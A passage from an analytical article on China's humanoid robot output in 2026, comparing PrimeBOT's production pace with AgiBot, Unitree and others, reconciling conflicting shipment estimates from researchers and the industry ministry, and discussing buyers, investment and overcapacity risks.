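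| Segway Navimow | lawn mowers | one million made by April 2026 |

### How fast the others got there

AgiBot, whose affiliates control PrimeBOT's parent company, is the closest comparison. It built six prototypes in 2023 and began mass production in August 2024, according to *智元第15000台具身机器人下线，国产人形机器人形成先发优势* (叶, 2026). It announced its 5,000th robot on 8 December 2025, its 10,000th on 30 March 2026 and its 15,000th on 28 June. Peng Zhihui said the 20,000th followed in September (第一财经, *今年上半年智元整体收入近20亿元*, 2026).

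| | AgiBot | PrimeBOT |
|---|---|---|
| First 5,000 | about 16 months from the start of mass production | 35 days from the first day of sale |
| Second 5,000 | 112 days | 14 days |
| Third 5,000 | 90 days | |
| Fourth 5,000 | 65 to 94 days | |

AgiBot averaged 56 robots a day in its third batch, while PrimeBOT averaged 357 a day in the fastest two weeks for which figures were published. PrimeBOT was faster partly because it used suppliers, such as Lens, that AgiBot had already spent two years developing.

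AgiBot also says orders drive its production. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) puts the company's capacity at more than 100,000 robots a year, or about 275 a day, so it was using perhaps a fifth of that capacity. Waiting for orders will make a company look slower than one that builds ahead of them.

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, told reporters that the company had made 10,000 to 20,000 of its G1 humanoids since May 2024, which is 11 to 22 a day over two and a half years. That range is too wide for a ranking, but Internet Info Agency (2026) narrows it a little by putting Unitree's total at about 11,000 two-legged humanoids of all models by early June. Unitree was shipping roughly 1,000 a month at the time, so about 16,000 by November seems a fair guess.

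UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, can make 10,000 industrial humanoids a year, according to TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot*. At one robot every ten minutes, making that many takes about 1,670 hours, close to a year of single shifts. But UBTECH delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Its 2026 target for its main Walker S series is 5,000, according to 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*.

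Pudu and Navimow report much larger totals than PrimeBOT. Pudu Robotics (2025) announced its 100,000th robot in June 2025, from a factory that can make 100,000 a year. Segway Navimow (2026) went from a few thousand lawn mowers in 2022 to its millionth in April 2026. That is an average of more than 600 a day for over four years, well above PrimeBOT's daily rate in its best fortnight. Like robot vacuums, though, the mowers are consumer embodied AI only in the broad sense.

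Ordinary industrial robots, mostly fixed arms, are even more numerous. Factories installed over 600,000 of them in 2025 and now have 5 million in operation, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026).

### What one robot counts for

Production totals count a Q1 the same as a factory robot twice its height. Even one company's total can include several types of robot. AGIBOT's first 5,000 "humanoids" included 1,742 full-size robots, 1,846 half-size ones and 1,412 from the G-series, which has a human-like torso on a wheeled base, according to the company's December announcement (AGIBOT, 2025).

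A full-size humanoid needs much stronger motors and gears than a Q1, and a bigger battery. 师天浩观察 reports that Jiang Lei, chief scientist at a national humanoid research centre, puts the cost of building a humanoid at around 100,000 yuan. Computing hardware accounts for 20,000 to 30,000 yuan of that, at least the retail price of a basic Q1.

The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, worth over $740 million, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). The average is about $30,000 per robot, ten times the starting price of a Q1 or T1. At that starting price, 10,000 PrimeBOT robots would be worth roughly as much as 1,000 average humanoids, or 4% of the world market by value for those six months.

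The robots also have to meet different demands. A Q1 can miss a dance step while entertaining a child with little consequence, but a G2 that fails on a production line holds up the people working next to it. At the electronics maker Longcheer's plant in Nanchang, eight of AgiBot's G2 robots test tablets at the pace of the line. 叶 reports that, according to AgiBot, they handled more than 17,500 tablets during a six-day run in June, with a success rate of 99.99%.

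The 10,000 robots are better evidence of progress in low-cost assembly than of progress in what humanoids can do. The Q1 is still a difficult product, because homes are less predictable than test benches and building a walking robot to sell for 20,000 yuan takes skills that an expensive factory robot may not require.

### The American estimate behind the 97%

Zhang reports that Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. The figure comes from a report that Smart Analytics Global (SAG), a research firm in San Francisco, published on 9 August. Bloomberg covered it the next day, the state broadcaster CCTV cited Bloomberg, and 第一财经's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量占全球97% 智元超越宇树登顶人形机器人出货榜首* (2026) cited CCTV. Zhang had also co-written Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) that week. Like the reports of PrimeBOT's milestone,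 these articles all rely on one source.

SAG's numbers are at least consistent with each other. AgiBot's 8,400 shipments and 44% share imply a world total of about 19,100:

8,400 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 19,100

Unitree's 5,900 and 31% give nearly the same result, and 19,100 is the total that SAG published.

Industry totals are estimates because most humanoid makers are private companies that don't publish audited unit sales. Researchers usually have to combine company statements with information from suppliers and customers. For 2025, the research firm Omdia ranked AgiBot first, with 5,168 shipments, as reported in The Robot Report's *AGIBOT produces 15,000th robot, marking a milestone in embodied AI deployment* (2026). Omdia put Unitree at 4,200, according to CGTN (2026), but Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) ranks Unitree first, with over 5,500. These two counts for a single company differ by more than 1,300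 robots, so totals for the whole industry are unlikely to be precise.

### The ministry's 40,000

According to Zhang's article, China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the 19,100 shipped worldwide in half a year.

This forecast comes from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Gan Xiaobin, a deputy head of its science and technology department, gave it at a press conference in Shanghai on 7 July, according to 新华网's *今年我国人形机器人整机产量有望突破10万台* (2026). About a week later, vice-minister Ke Jixin said at a standards meeting in Shangyu that China had made about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, according to C114's *工信部：我国人形机器人今年产量或将超过10万台* (2026). Neither report defines a humanoid or lists the companies counted.

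Both officials spoke of production, but by 20 August reports were using the 40,000 figure for shipments. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry report that put China's shipments above 40,000 and its share of the world total at 97%. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) attributes both figures to Zhang Feng, the head of an industry body.

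The 40,000 and 97% figures appear to come from two different counts. If 40,000 robots were 97% of the world total, that total would be about 41,000, more than double SAG's. The industry body may have calculated its own 97%, but more likely somebody combined the ministry's output figure with SAG's percentage.

### Why the counts differ

Sources give at least five totals for the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three of them.

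| Who counted | Humanoids, January to June 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| SAG | 19,100 | shipped worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | shipped worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | shipped worldwide, over 19,000 of them in China |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, a Chinese industry group | over 30,000 | shipped by Chinese companies |
| Industry ministry | over 40,000 | made in China |

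IDC's 19,000 covers the Chinese market and SAG's 19,100 covers the world, so the similarity is a coincidence. Their shares for China also differ in scope. IDC's 77.9% counts robots shipped in China, while SAG's 97% counts robots from Chinese companies, wherever the buyers are.

Even reports on a single firm's data can confuse these. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that AgiBot shipped over 8,600 robots, giving it 35% of the world market and over 45% of the Chinese market. But 45% of 19,000 is about 8,600, so the Chinese share is right only if almost all of AgiBot's robots stayed in China. AGIBOT (2026) says a substantial number went to other countries.

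The difference between IDC's 25,000 and the ministry's 40,000 is harder to explain. One possible reason is that officials count wheeled robots as humanoids and market researchers don't. The ministry runs a programme to put humanoids to work in real settings, and its planning form, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, published by Beijing's city government, lets applicants tick "legged", "wheeled" or "other" under humanoids.

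However, the researchers evidently do count wheeled robots. AgiBot made about 9,000 robots of all types in the first half, judging by the dates of its milestones, and the three firms estimate its shipments at 8,400, 8,600 and 9,700. If they had left out the wheeled G-series, which was 28% of AgiBot's first 5,000 robots, their estimates should be closer to 6,500. Counterpoint also ranks Galbot third, and Galbot is known for wheeled robots.

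Unsold stock could also create a gap, because the ministry counts robots made and the others count robots shipped, but it is unlikely to explain this one. AgiBot and Unitree together made perhaps 16,000 robots and shipped most of them, so the other Chinese makers would have built about 24,000 in six months. SAG puts shipments by all other companies in the world at only 4,800, which means these small firms would have had to build about five robots for each one they shipped.

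Robot size looks like a more promising explanation for the different totals. IDC lists Booster Robotics, maker of the 95-centimetre K1, among the leading suppliers. Counterpoint leaves Booster out of its top five, although the fifth-placed company shipped only 650 robots, according to 凤凰网科技's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026). Counterpoint may therefore exclude some small humanoids that IDC includes. If the ministry also counts classroom kits and desktop robots with two arms and two legs, its total could easily be thousands higher.

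Some robots may also be counted twice. Lens assembles complete humanoids for other brands, so a survey that collects output figures from both factories and brands could include the same machine in both. Nobody has published evidence of this, but double counting is a common problem in industrial statistics.

The figures for 2025 also differ. The German think tank MERICS puts China's output at 12,800 humanoids, while Ke puts it at 20,000. The ministry may be right if it is counting a broad category, but until it publishes its definition, market researchers' totals are a safer basis for comparison.

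PrimeBOT's share depends on which total is used. Its 10,000 robots are a tenth of the ministry's 100,000 for the year, about a sixth of the 60,000 that SAG forecasts worldwide, and a fifth of Counterpoint's 50,000. All three shares are valid only if the forecasters would count the Q1 and T1 as humanoids.

### Whether AgiBot's figures include PrimeBOT

The shipment estimates for the first half can't meaningfully include PrimeBOT, because they end on 30 June and PrimeBOT handed over its first robots on 1 October.

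It is less clear whether AgiBot's own total of 20,000 includes PrimeBOT's robots, because it runs to September, when PrimeBOT was already building them. 叶 lists four AgiBot series: the full-size Yuanzheng, the half-size Lingxi, the wheeled Jingling and the four-legged Kutuo. Neither the Q1 nor the T1 is among them, and the two companies keep separate counts and hold separate ceremonies. AgiBot doesn't appear to have said outright that it excludes PrimeBOT's robots, but PrimeBOT had made so few by September that they would hardly change the total.

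How PrimeBOT's robots are counted will matter much more for the second half of the year. If AgiBot keeps making 50 to 80 robots a day and its affiliate PrimeBOT more than 200, PrimeBOT will have built several times as many as AgiBot in the last quarter. A researcher who ranks companies by who controls them would add the two together, which would make AgiBot's lead over Unitree look far larger. One who ranks brands might put PrimeBOT first in the world. One who excludes robots under a metre tall would leave out the Q1.

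The national total also depends on whether small robots are counted. To reach 100,000 from just over 40,000, China needs up to 60,000 more humanoids between July and December, or about 326 a day. PrimeBOT alone averaged more than that in its best fortnight. If the ministry counts the Q1 and T1, China could meet its forecast largely with small robots for children and hobbyists. That growth would not quite match Zhang's description of China taking AI "from laboratories into factories".

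### Why output is growing

Suppliers are a large part of the explanation. Electric cars and humanoids both need motors, power electronics, batteries, sensors and chips, which China already makes in great numbers. 刘佳宁 (2026) argues in *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点 预计全年产量超过10万台* that humanoids are following the path of Chinese electric cars and benefiting from that industry's experience with motors and mass production. PrimeBOT fits this account well because its assemblers come from the phone and car industries.

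Robots are also getting cheaper. In IDC's figures, shipments grew by 432.1% in a year and their value by 322.7%, which implies that the average price fell by about a fifth:

4.227 ÷ 5.321 ≈ 0.79

This may be partly because buyers chose smaller models. But 胡 (2026), in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*, also reports that some models' prices have fallen.

The state is a customer as well as a sponsor. Local governments, industrial parks and state-owned companies set up innovation platforms, offer places to use robots and buy robots, according to IDC, as summarised in 第一财经's *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* (2026). On the ministry's planning form, each applicant has to state how many robots it will have in use by November 2026. The worked example is a battery factory where ten humanoids plug in high-voltage test connectors, with a required success rate of 99%.

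Private money has arrived even faster. Investors put 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) into Chinese embodied AI across 322 deals in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). That is nearly 19 times the value of all humanoids shipped worldwide in those months, though the comparison is loose because embodied AI covers more than humanoids. Companies with that much funding can build factories well before they have enough customers for the output.

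### Who buys humanoids

Few customers so far are households or ordinary factories. According to IDC, 69% of humanoids in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres, down from 83.8% in 2025. Counterpoint puts the share for a similar group at over 60%, followed by guiding visitors and shoppers at about 19%, manufacturing at 13% and warehouses at 5%.

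SAG seems to disagree, since it puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%, but SAG and IDC may just be using different categories. For example, a company that hires out a dancing robot for a shop opening is a commercial user, but IDC would list the robot under performances.

AgiBot's best-known customers use more of its robots to entertain and guide visitors than to do factory work. Gasgoo reports that more than 300 perform and give tours at a theme park in Hengqin, and another 100 guide shoppers. The widely reported tablet inspection line uses eight. MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people, which helps explain why factories still buy few of them.

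Data-collection centres are unusual customers because they buy robots, in effect, to help make later robots worth buying. People there guide the robots through tasks, and developers train better models on the recordings. This work is useful, but the centres will stop ordering once they have enough robots or once local governments no longer want to pay for them.

PrimeBOT is trying to sell to a different group. According to IDC, the first real shipments to homes came only this year, from makers of small, cheap humanoids. 师天浩观察 reports that experts interviewed by the magazine 瞭望 mostly expect robots to spread through industry and business first, then to a few wealthy households, and only later to everyone else. Strong sales to theme parks and universities therefore don't show that families want a Q1, though PrimeBOT could still find a market among families if theme parks stopped buying.

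### Warnings of too many robots

In November 2025 Li Chao, a spokesperson for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the humanoid robot industry had to balance speed against the risk of a bubble. China then had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. Li wanted to prevent near-identical products from flooding the market and squeezing out research.

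The warning was mainly about copycat products, but the published capacities suggest that factories could also sit idle. AgiBot says it can make 100,000 robots a year, UBTECH can make 10,000 at Liuzhou, and Leju has a new line that can make another 10,000, although it shipped only 650 humanoids in the first half. Together, the three companies could make twice as many robots as SAG expects the world to buy in 2026.

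Spare capacity probably does less harm here than in steel or cars, because much of a robot line consists of workbenches and people who can assemble other products. The position of smaller makers is more worrying. If at least 150 companies share the 4,800 robots in SAG's count that didn't come from AgiBot or Unitree, they average at most 32 each in six months. Few can survive on that without investors. Swancor, a resin company that started making robots, is the kind of newcomer Li described, though it has AgiBot's backing.

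The competition affects even a successful company like Unitree. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 70% from a year earlier to 665 million yuan, but its net profit fell 17% to 113 million. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) notes that its robots still go mainly to commercial shows and research, and have yet to prove their value in large-scale production.

Unitree's profit fell mostly because the company chose to spend more on research. It spent 127 million yuan in the quarter, about 91 million more than a year before, largely on AI models and the computing power to train them. Without that increase, profit would have risen. The fall is poor evidence of weak demand, since customers bought far more than in 2025.

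Unitree's gross margin is more troubling. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) calculates that it fell from 58.4% in the first quarter to 50.6% in the third. At the first-quarter margin, Unitree would have made about 52 million yuan more gross profit on its third-quarter sales. A margin of about 50% is still comfortable for a hardware company and leaves Unitree room to cut prices further. PrimeBOT, whose robots already start at 19,999 yuan, probably has much less room.
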